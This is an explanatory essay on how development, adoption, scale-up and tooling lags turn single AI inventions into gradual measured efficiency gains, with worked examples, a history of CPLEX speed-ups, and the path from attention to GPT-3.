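# How adoption and scale-up lags turn single AI inventions into gradual efficiency gains

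## What the lags are and how efficiency gains are measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to build and train AI models, as distinct from growth in the computing power they use for training. Researchers measure it by tracking how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance and how fast that amount falls. For language models, which learn to predict text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

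That curve is smooth, but inventions arrive at distinct times. Attention, a technique that lets a network weigh the parts of its input against each other, appeared in 2014. The transformer, the architecture built around it, followed in 2017, and GPT-3, OpenAI's very large transformer, in 2020. Measured efficiency may rise gradually because the field produces a steady stream of small inventions. Or a few large inventions may account for most of the gain, with each taking years to reach the models in the data. To tell which, we need to know what delays are involved and what exactly the curve measures.

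### Four lags

*Development lag* is the time from the first statement of an idea to a version that beats the established method. *Adoption lag* runs from a working version to the method's use in other developers' leading models. *Scale-up lag* runs from a method's first success to its use at the largest training budgets. *Tooling lag* is the time a method spends waiting for the software, hardware or training recipes that make it practical. For an imaginary method they might fall like this:

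| Year | Event | Lags that start or end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A paper states the idea | Development lag starts |
| 1 | Work stalls for want of fast enough software | Tooling lag starts |
| 2 | The software arrives and a first version works | Tooling lag ends after 1 year; adoption lag starts |
| 3 | A version beats the established method | Development lag ends after 3 years; scale-up lag starts |
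| 5 | Other developers' leading models use the method | Adoption lag ends after 3 years |
| 7 | The largest training runs use the method | Scale-up lag ends after 4 years |

The four lags add up to eleven years, but only seven years have passed because the lags overlap. Tooling lag is more a cause of delay than a stage, and it can occur during any of the others. For example, a method may work well on a small model years before there is software to spread it across thousands of chips.

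Scale-up lag also has its own cause. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of methods that bring little benefit, or even do harm, at a modest amount of compute but bring large benefits once compute grows. A developer who tests such a method with little compute sees no reason to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a lab may therefore have to commit a lot of compute before it can tell a transformative method from a mediocre one.

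### The trouble with dating an invention

The length of a lag depends on when the invention is dated, and inventions usually have more than one possible date. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available hardware determines which research ideas succeed, gives three dates for backpropagation. Researchers invented this procedure, which calculates how each weight in a neural network should change to reduce the network's errors, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Hooker dates convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, to 1982, and the form that uses backpropagation to 1989. Both inventions became famous in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet classified photographs more accurately than any earlier system.

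Convolutional networks took thirty years to succeed if we count from the first version, or twenty-three if we count from the version that resembles the modern one. The answer also depends on what counts as success. The 1989 networks could already read handwritten digits with some success, and if that is the end point, development took seven years and adoption took the next twenty-three. People can agree on all the historical facts and still reach these different answers.

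The length of a lag depends on whether it is measured from the first idea, the first working version or the first win over the established method. The first idea is the least reliable starting point, because historians who keep looking can nearly always find an earlier paper, which makes the lag longer. The first win is easier to observe, but its date depends on the task. Comparing lags across inventions is meaningful only if they are all measured from the same kind of date.

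Hooker attributes the long wait mostly to tooling lag. Ordinary processors pass data back and forth to memory through a narrow channel, which makes them poorly suited to the huge matrix multiplications that neural networks consist of. Graphics processors, developed for video games and animation, happened to do this well, and researchers began to repurpose them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software also caused delays. LISP and Prolog, the favoured AI languages of the time, suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that AlexNet takes only a few more lines of code than LeNet, its much older relative, and that what took months of work in 2012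 can now be written in a dozen lines.

This account is persuasive as history, but it doesn't show how many of the thirty years were due to hardware. Hooker notes how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. Researchers also lacked data. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet became known for classifying, dates only from 2009.

### Compute, loss and the size of a gain

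Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

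Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3; at one in two the loss would be about 0.7. Lower is better. With a given training method, loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and Ho and colleagues build on a standard formula for this:

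*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text get bigger. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data.

Because loss falls predictably with compute, researchers can express an improvement in method as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with the new method on compute *C* performs as well as one trained with the old method on compute *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, if the new method needs 1 unit of compute where the old one needed 3, the gain is 3.

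In practice the second number is often a guess, because nobody spends heavily to train an obsolete method. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and frequently could only give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. There could be no gain on tasks where a calculator doesn't help.

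The gain may also change with the amount of compute. A scale-invariant innovation has about the same gain at every scale, so one experiment is enough to measure it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates a scale-dependent innovation with a method worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, whereas earlier work used a single number.

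Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. If a method has a gain of 3, ten units of physical compute give thirty units of effective compute, which is the amount the reference method would need to perform as well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency. They call the estimate speculative, and it is, because the 25-fold figure comes from image classifiers, while the largest runs of the period included systems that played Go.

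*GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), lists other things that a single multiplier hides, including one that bears directly on lags. Algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible, but effective compute treats the two as the same. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a workable simplification.

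### What a trend line can track

The most familiar kind of chart plots the best model at each date. It looks like a staircase because it changes only when somebody sets a record. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, study such records across 385 AI tasks and more than 10,000 algorithms, and model them as a mixture of rare radical resets and many small refinements of the current leader. But a record may result as much from more compute as from a better method, so the chart is a poor measure of efficiency unless it is corrected for compute.

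A second approach follows the average model, by fitting a curve through everything in a dataset. Ho and colleagues did this with about 231 language models. Their basic formula multiplies each model's parameters and data by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date:

*N*(effective) = *N* × e^(α′(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year, *Y*₀ a reference year and α′ the rate of progress, and the data term has the same form. The formula assumes that the rate is constant, so a sudden jump in the middle of the period would appear as a somewhat steeper slope over the whole period. The smoothness of the fitted curve is therefore not evidence that progress was smooth. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the study, says in its summary that the model can't reliably estimate the effect of single innovations.

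Fits of this sort also treat efficiency as depending only on the date, which implies that every lab has software of the same quality at any given moment. That is plainly false. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter concedes this weakness in their own earlier paper, and according to one critic the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The assumption is especially unhelpful for studying lags, because adoption lag is a difference between labs at the same moment.

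The remaining option is to hold performance fixed and track the least compute any method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet's accuracy as the target and retrained later image classifiers until they matched it. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. MobileNet, from 2017, needed 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet needed 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. Hernandez and Brown summarise this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. That is a fair summary, but it rests on five improvements, and none of the models they tested lowered the compute record between GoogLeNet in 2014 and MobileNet in 2017.

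The measure is also sensitive to small changes in the target accuracy. AlexNet gained 0.3 percentage points of accuracy in the last third of its training, and if training had stopped before then, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the broader criticism that the result depends on the benchmark and the threshold. An easy target makes better methods look unimportant, since old methods can soon reach it with more compute. With a hard target, old methods might need enormous amounts of compute, so better methods get nearly all the credit.

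The trend line can start only once some model has reached the target, so the 44-fold gain leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Hernandez and Brown point this out, and they suspect that the step that first makes a capability possible is often larger than the gains that follow, perhaps worth a factor of 100 or more. This omission is a serious limitation for anyone looking for breakthroughs in efficiency trends.

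The choice of line greatly affects the estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, against about 3 in the study by Ho and colleagues. Both figures are called algorithmic progress, but part of the gap between them comes from MIRI's later period and part from its inclusion of post-training, the further work developers do on a model after its main training run.

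### Training efficiency and everything downstream

All of these measures concern the cost of training a model. The cost of running it afterwards, known as inference, has its own trend. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three published estimates with halving times between six and eight months. It argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because two are for training and the third is for inference, where much of the saving comes from using large models to teach small ones.

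Use in products and effects on the wider economy come later still. In the model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms and more compute raise what AI systems can do, and those capabilities affect economic output through a separate relationship with its own bottlenecks. By their figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Nobody would expect economic output to have grown nearly that fast. Hernandez and Brown recall that personal computers took about 30 years from the start of the information technology era to reach half of American homes. The main subject here is training efficiency, and all four lags can pass before a method visibly affects the economy.

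## How a one-time gain can turn into a gradual curve

Suppose researchers find a method that cuts training compute tenfold, and nobody finds anything else for a decade. Measured efficiency may jump tenfold in a single year, or it may climb slowly over most of the decade. This depends on how adoption and scale-up are spread over time and on which trend line an observer draws.

A long lag alone delays the jump in efficiency without making it gradual. If every developer waits three years and then adopts the method in the same month, the curve stays flat for three years and then jumps tenfold. If they all wait eight years, the same jump comes five years later. For the curve to rise gradually, something has to vary. Developers may adopt at different times, the method may start out worse than its rival and improve, or its gain may grow as training runs get bigger.

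### Developers who adopt at different times

Take a set of models in which a share *s* uses the new method. Each of those models has a gain of 10 over the old method, and each of the others has a gain of 1. Analysts usually average multipliers on a logarithmic scale, which gives the geometric mean. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 1 is 0, so the average logarithm is simply *s*, and

average gain = 10^*s*

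| Share of models using the method | Average gain | Gain of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 10 |

If the rows are a year apart, the average doubles in each of the last two years. Someone who saw only the average could reasonably report that efficiency was doubling every year or so, and credit it to a steady stream of inventions. The best model, however, has the whole gain as soon as the first leading developer adopts the invention.

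The same reasoning gives an average of *G*^*s* for any gain *G*, where *s* is the share of developers whose delay has ended by a given date. The slope therefore depends on how widely the delays are spread, not on how long they are. If developers adopt a tenfold gain at an even pace over four years, the average grows 1.8-fold a year. If they all adopt within one year, it grows tenfold in that year. So the steps are sharper when every lab waits exactly four years than when labs wait anywhere from a few months to three years, even though the four-year lags are longer.

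The shape of the curve also depends on the type of average. When 30% of developers have switched, the geometric mean of their efficiency gains is 2.0, but the arithmetic mean is 3.7. A third measure is how much compute the whole field saves if every developer trains a model to the same performance. At 30%, this is a factor of only 1.4, because the developers who haven't switched account for nearly all the compute. All three measures rise gradually from 1 to 10 as more developers switch, instead of in a single step.

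Real datasets contain this kind of mixture. In the sample that Ho and colleagues used to estimate the effect of the transformer, 103 models were transformers and 127 were not. At that share, about 45%, a tenfold gain would raise the average by a factor of 2.8. The share must have risen over the period they studied, since the transformer did not exist before 2017.

Staggered adoption mainly affects lines drawn through the average, but it can also spread out gains in the record if small developers adopt first. For example, suppose three labs have 10, 30 and 100 units of compute, and the smallest is first to adopt a method that makes compute ten times as effective. It reaches 100 units of effective compute, which only ties with the leader. The record then rises in two roughly threefold steps, to 300 when the middle lab adopts the method and to 1,000 when the largest does. This is scale-up lag,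 and it smooths the record only when the early adopters have much less compute than the leader.

### A new method that starts behind

A new method often performs worse than the established one at first. Until it does better, its improvement doesn't affect the record, because the record at any date is the better of the two methods' results.

In the following example, the old method gets 1.5 times more efficient each year. The new method starts out a tenth as efficient but triples its efficiency each year.

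| Year | Old method | New method | Better of the two | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5× |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.5× |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.5× |
| 4 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 2.4× |
| 5 | 7.6 | 24 | 24 | 3.0× |
| 6 | 11 | 73 | 73 | 3.0× |

The new method starts a factor of 10 behind the old one and gains on it by a factor of 3/1.5 = 2 each year, so it catches up when 2^*t* = 10, after about 3.3 years. The two methods are equally good at that point, so the record can't jump, but its growth rate rises from 1.5-fold to threefold a year. The growth rate always rises when a new method overtakes an old one, because a method that is behind can only catch up by improving faster.

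A chart of these records would show progress speeding up around year 4, but not that the decisive idea dates from year 0 or earlier. Diffusion models, which took six years to overtake generative adversarial networks (GANs) in image generation, may be an example.

Overtaking produces a gentle bend only if the new method improves in public and on the same benchmark as the established one. If its developer keeps it private until year 5, the record more than triples on the day of release, from 7.6 to 24. The same thing happens if researchers test the new method only on problems where nobody compares it with the established one.

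Record performance in other technologies seems to improve more often in sudden jumps than gradually. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tracks the best level reached in 29 capabilities and identifies 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 of which lasted a single year. The single-year share stays between 72% and 83% across most of the tested thresholds for a substantial advance. In a further test on 73 three-year windows, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the improvement, measured in logarithms, compared with the 33% expected if progress were perfectly even.

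Some of this concentration comes from the design, because every window starts with an advance, which favors the first year. The data also measure what products can do, not the compute needed to train a model. Still, if new methods usually won by overtaking older ones in public, we would expect more episodes to last several years. Perhaps developers rarely release the versions that lose.

Which of two methods is more efficient can also depend on the amount of compute. Ho and colleagues note that older architectures can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. One example is the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. As training budgets grow, the lead can pass from one method to the other even if neither method changes.

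### Gains that grow with compute

For many methods, the reducible loss (the part of the loss that more training can remove) falls as a power of training compute, *C*. Suppose it is *p* × *C*^−*a* for the old method and *q* × *C*^−*b* for the new one, where *p* and *q* are constants and *b* is greater than *a*, so the new method benefits more from extra compute.

To find the compute-equivalent gain of a model trained with the new method on compute *C*, we need the compute *C′* at which the old method would match it:

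*p* × *C′*^−*a* = *q* × *C*^−*b*

Solving for *C′* gives

*C′* = (*p*/*q*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a*)

and dividing by *C* gives the gain:

*C′*/*C* = (*p*/*q*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

The first factor is a constant, so the gain grows as *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, which is the scale-invariant case. If *b* is 35% larger than *a*, the exponent is 0.35 and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.2.

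If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6-fold, each year. After six years it is 19 times its starting size. The whole increase comes from developers training bigger models with the same method, without any new ideas.

These inputs are close to published ones. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, and they assume that compute at the frontier grows 4.2-fold a year. Together, these figures imply an exponent of 0.34. But the exponents they fit to the two loss curves, 0.093 and 0.067, imply 0.39, which would make the gain grow 1.7-fold a year and reach 27-fold after six years. The evidence that the slope exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The result is very sensitive to the exponents because small differences compound. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the two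 exponents by a quarter in either direction, holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, their estimate of total progress ranges from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold.

The gain also depends on whether the formula uses the old method's compute or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's, which makes the exponent 1 − *a*/*b*, or 0.26 for the same pair of curves. With 4.1-fold annual growth, the gain then rises only 1.4-fold a year and reaches 9-fold after six years. Both versions are correct. The 19-fold figure is how much the old method's compute budget would have to increase to match the newest models. The 9-fold figure is how much compute the new method would save a developer who wanted only what the old method could achieve on the latest budget.

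An analyst who uses the old method as the reference would see effective compute rise 6.7-fold a year and attribute a factor of 4.1 to compute and 1.6 to better algorithms. This split is misleading because the apparent algorithmic gains would stop as soon as compute stopped growing. Forethought describes how observers then mistake the new method's growing lead over the old one for the arrival of additional algorithms.

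The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The gain of these models over LSTMs grows by the 63% a year mentioned above, but their gain over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of 2, by the researchers' estimate, so the measured rate of progress with that reference is zero.

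The same issue arises when progress is measured by capability instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. A better method can raise the whole line, which gives the same benefit at every level of compute, or make it steeper, so the benefit grows with compute. A steeper line leads to the same kind of formula as above, with the ratio of the two slopes in place of *b*/*a*. The study's main estimate assumes that progress only raises the line, and the study leaves changes in slope for future work.

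This mechanism disappears, however, when the observer holds performance fixed. The old and new methods each need a certain amount of compute to reach a given loss, and the ratio between those amounts doesn't change when somebody trains a bigger model. A scale-dependent method therefore shows up as a single step. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, for a fixed target, so growing training runs can't have produced it in this way. They say that a fuller accounting would include scale dependence. The rate would then depend on the size of the model.

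Scale dependence and staggered adoption can act together. Suppose the gain starts at 1 and grows 1.6-fold a year as above, while the share of models using the method rises by 15 percentage points a year. The average gain is 1.3 after two years, 3.3 after four and 14 after six. Its annual growth increases from about 1.1-fold in the first year to 2.3-fold in the sixth, because both the gain and adoption are rising. An observer would conclude that algorithmic progress was accelerating, even though the whole increase came from one method invented before the period began.

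### When the compute already exists

The 19-fold gain took six years because developers needed six years to build up the compute. If they discover the method after the compute is in place, they don't have to wait. The table compares a method found in year 0 with the same method found in year 6, with the gain in year 0 set to 1.

| Year | Compute | Gain if found in year 0 | Gain if found in year 6 |
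|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.6 | none |
| 2 | 17 | 2.7 | none |
| 3 | 69 | 4.4 | none |
| 4 | 283 | 7.2 | none |
| 5 | 1,159 | 11.8 | none |
| 6 | 4,750 | 19 | 19 |

Both discoveries end at the same level, but the late one reaches it in a single step. The early one rose gradually because compute was growing, so the same kind of invention may look gradual in one decade and abrupt in the next.

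Forethought makes the same point with the example of a method that improves efficiency 3-fold today but might improve it 100-fold if it were discovered later, when training runs were larger. If the gain scales with compute to the power 0.35, that increase would take about 22,000 times more compute, or seven years of growth at 4.1-fold a year. So a delay has to be fairly long before the eventual jump in efficiency becomes very large.

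There is also reason to doubt that a valuable method would go unnoticed for so long. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly miss it. The method in the table would also be hard to miss. By year 6, a test with a hundredth of the largest budget would already show a gain of 3.9, and a test with a tenth would show 8.6. The more compute researchers have for experiments, the sooner they should find such a method, which limits how large a gain can build up before it is discovered.

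This argument is weaker for a method that looks useless in small-scale tests, and it assumes that researchers try the idea. Existing compute also removes only one source of delay. Tooling lag may remain, and a lab will probably try the method in progressively larger runs before using it in its largest. If that takes a year, the 19-fold gain is spread over a year, which is still a much steeper curve than the original.

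### Thirty years of theory in one release

In mixed-integer programming, a field outside AI, a lag made progress more abrupt. Mixed-integer programming is a branch of optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, as when a company decides which factories to open. Businesses solve these problems with commercial software such as CPLEX, one of the leading packages, which Robert Bixby helped create. Bixby describes what happened in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012).

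By the early 1970s, commercial solvers relied on branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that can't contain the best answer. Over the next 25 years, mathematicians found many improvements. The most important were cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. In the 1980s, two groups of researchers built such ideas into existing commercial solvers and solved real problems that had looked intractable. Yet the vendors kept their basic algorithms from the 1970s. Their products got faster only because computers got faster and methods for ordinary linear programming, which the solvers use at every step, improved. MINTO, a research program from around 1991, used cutting planes systematically, but it was never widely used in practice.

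CPLEX's developers tried to include as many of the accumulated ideas as they could in version 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998. In late 2007 he measured the effect by running twelve versions of CPLEX on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each. For every pair of consecutive versions, he calculated the geometric mean of the ratios of their solution times on the problems that at least one of them solved. By this measure, version 6.5 was more than 10 times faster than version 6.0. A chart in slides from Gurobi (2010), the maker of a newer solver, labels this step "Mined Theoretical Backlog: 1998".

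The same chart puts the total speed-up from 1991 to 2007 at 29,530-fold. Spread evenly over sixteen years, that is about 1.9-fold a year, and a line fitted on the assumption of steady progress would give roughly that rate. But version 6.0 brought little or no improvement, while the next step, from 6.0 to 6.5, accounts for more than a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second-largest step, a factor of nearly 5.5 from version 2.1 to 3.0, reflects the maturing of another old idea, the dual simplex algorithm, which dates from 1954.

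Bixby was testing software he had worked on, but his test probably understates the jump. When a version failed to solve a problem in time, he counted it as taking 30,000 seconds, although it might have needed far longer.

The delay did not make the gains gradual here, because vendors left the ideas out of their software for decades and then one vendor added many of them at once. A fairly steady flow of theory therefore produced a sudden jump in measured performance. The average customer may have seen smoother progress, since companies upgrade their software at different times, but Bixby measured the software itself rather than what customers were running.

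Some methods in the backlog had already been shown to work, but others still needed development or reassessment, although his account suggests that all of them were ready to program. For example, many specialists had long thought that one important family of cutting planes, devised by Ralph Gomory, was useless in practice. They changed their minds only when Egon Balas and colleagues revived it in the 1990s.

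AI developers can build up a similar backlog if they save several improvements for one release. The size of the resulting step is hard to predict from the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested four refinements to the original transformer one at a time, and the product of the gains was a factor of about 3.5. They measured a factor of 1.33 when they applied all four at once.

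## From attention to GPT-3: what filled the years 2014 to 2020

Attention began as a fix for one kind of translation program. The neural translators of 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks, a family that includes the LSTM. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, because a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

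Their encoder kept a separate vector, *h*ⱼ, for each source word. Before writing word *i* of the translation, the decoder took a weighted average of these vectors:

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

The weight αᵢⱼ reflects how relevant source word *j* is to the decoder's next word. A small network scores each such pair, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The scoring network is trained with the rest of the system, so nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

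### 2014 to 2016: from a university network to Google's translator

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the idea on English-to-French translation and scored the results with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. After about five days of training, a network without attention scored 17.8 and one with attention scored 26.8. Longer training raised the attention network's score to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system that assembled translations from stored phrases, scored 33.3. The attention network's main weakness was rare words, because its vocabulary included only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. On sentences made up only of those words, it scored 36.2 and Moses scored 35.6.

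So attention worked in September 2014 but did not yet beat the established phrase-based method overall. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that attention added 2.8 BLEU in English-to-German translation. In August 2015, an ensemble that pooled the predictions of eight attention-based networks set a record of 23.0 BLEU, compared with 20.7 for the phrase-based winner of the 2014 competition. By this benchmark, the development lag was at most eleven months.

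Google needed another year to build attention into a production system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, write that neural translators had usually been less accurate than phrase-based ones on the very large datasets behind the best public services. They blame this on neural systems being slow to train and run, handling rare words poorly, and sometimes leaving parts of a sentence untranslated. They addressed these problems mostly through engineering, such as splitting rare words into common fragments and penalising translations that skipped parts of the source. To speed up translation, they used low-precision arithmetic on Google's own chip, the TPU, which translated a test set in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors.

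They also needed a way to train deeper networks. In their experience, plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let them use eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Judging by human raters' scores, the new system made roughly 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based one.

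This second year is arguably an adoption lag, because Google took over a method from a university group and much of the delay came from missing tools and training recipes. Someone who regards Google's phrase-based product, rather than the competition winner, as the established method would say that development took the full two years.

### 2017: translation without recurrence

Training a single English-to-French model for the production system took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics processors. Adding more hardware could help only so much, because a recurrent network can't process the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth. Wu and colleagues placed successive layers on different processors so that each layer could start before the previous one had finished. This constrained the design, because if every encoder layer had read the sentence in both directions, they could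 have used only two processors in parallel for that part of the model.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence. Each position in a layer of their transformer attends directly to the other positions, so the network can process a whole training sentence at once, and the number of sequential steps no longer grows with the sentence's length. The arithmetic per layer grows with *n*² × *d*, where *n* is the sentence length and *d* the width of the vectors, compared with *n* × *d*² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs less arithmetic when *n* is smaller than *d*, as it usually was in translation. Because attention alone gives the network no information about word order, the researchers added a signal for each word's position.

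They compared it with Google's recurrent translator and with ConvS2S, a convolutional rival:

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German training FLOP | French training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translator, one model | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Google's translator, ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
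| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German translation, even the base model, trained for twelve hours on eight P100 chips, beat every earlier system with a small fraction of the compute. The French result is less clear, partly because the base model lost to a single copy of Google's translator. The big model's French score is also inconsistent, at 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0 it would trail both ensembles, although it used about a fiftieth of their compute.

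These compute figures are also estimates, which Vaswani and colleagues made by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip. If a recurrent network left its chips partly idle, that time still counted as compute, so some of the Transformer's saving may come from keeping the chips busier.

The length of the transformer's development lag depends on which idea counts as its start. The lag is almost three years if counted from attention, and about a year if counted from 2016, when a few researchers had already used attention without a recurrent network. If the idea is the full design, there was no lag, because the paper that introduced it also reported that it outperformed earlier methods. The one-year figure seems the most useful, since attention in a recurrent network was already a finished and successful method.

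### 2018 and 2019: training on unlabelled text

The first transformers learned from pairs of translated sentences, 4.5 million for German and 36 million for French. With datasets of that size, developers had little reason to use thousands of times more compute. Pretraining removed this limit because a network first learns to predict words in ordinary text, which needs no labels. Developers then fine-tune it on a specific task with a smaller labelled dataset.

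WildML's *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time* credits transformers with making pretraining work for language, and names ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's GPT as results. But ELMo and ULMFiT were recurrent networks, so the training objective was a separate contribution. It would probably have spread without the transformer, though on an architecture that was harder to scale.

OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, combined the two. It was a transformer of about 100 million parameters, trained to predict the next word. OpenAI was the first outside developer to adopt the transformer, after a lag of one year. Google's BERT, which followed in October, was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Other developers took longer to switch. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard set of speed tests for training hardware, still includes Google's recurrent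 translator alongside the more accurate transformer, to represent applications that used recurrent networks.

The next table shows how training compute grew. The figures from BERT onwards come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Those figures are calculated from parameter and token counts, so the comparison with the 2017 figure is rough.

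| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | 2017 | 0.2 billion | – | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 0.36 billion | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 0.36 billion | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

GPT-1 and GPT-2 are missing because Brown and colleagues give no compute figures for them. BERT-Large took less compute than the ensemble of recurrent translation models Google had trained two years earlier. So until 2019, the transformer's progress in this group of models did not depend on record amounts of compute.

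GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI used it to test whether a language model could do tasks without fine-tuning, using only instructions or examples in its input. The results were weak. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions correctly.

### 2020: what GPT-3 needed

GPT-3 used almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but had over a hundred times as many parameters. Because the design changed so little, most of the interval from 2019 to 2020 was scale-up lag. GPT-3 set records on some tests, but on Natural Questions it scored 29.9% when its input included a few worked examples, compared with 44.5% for a fine-tuned system that could look up documents.

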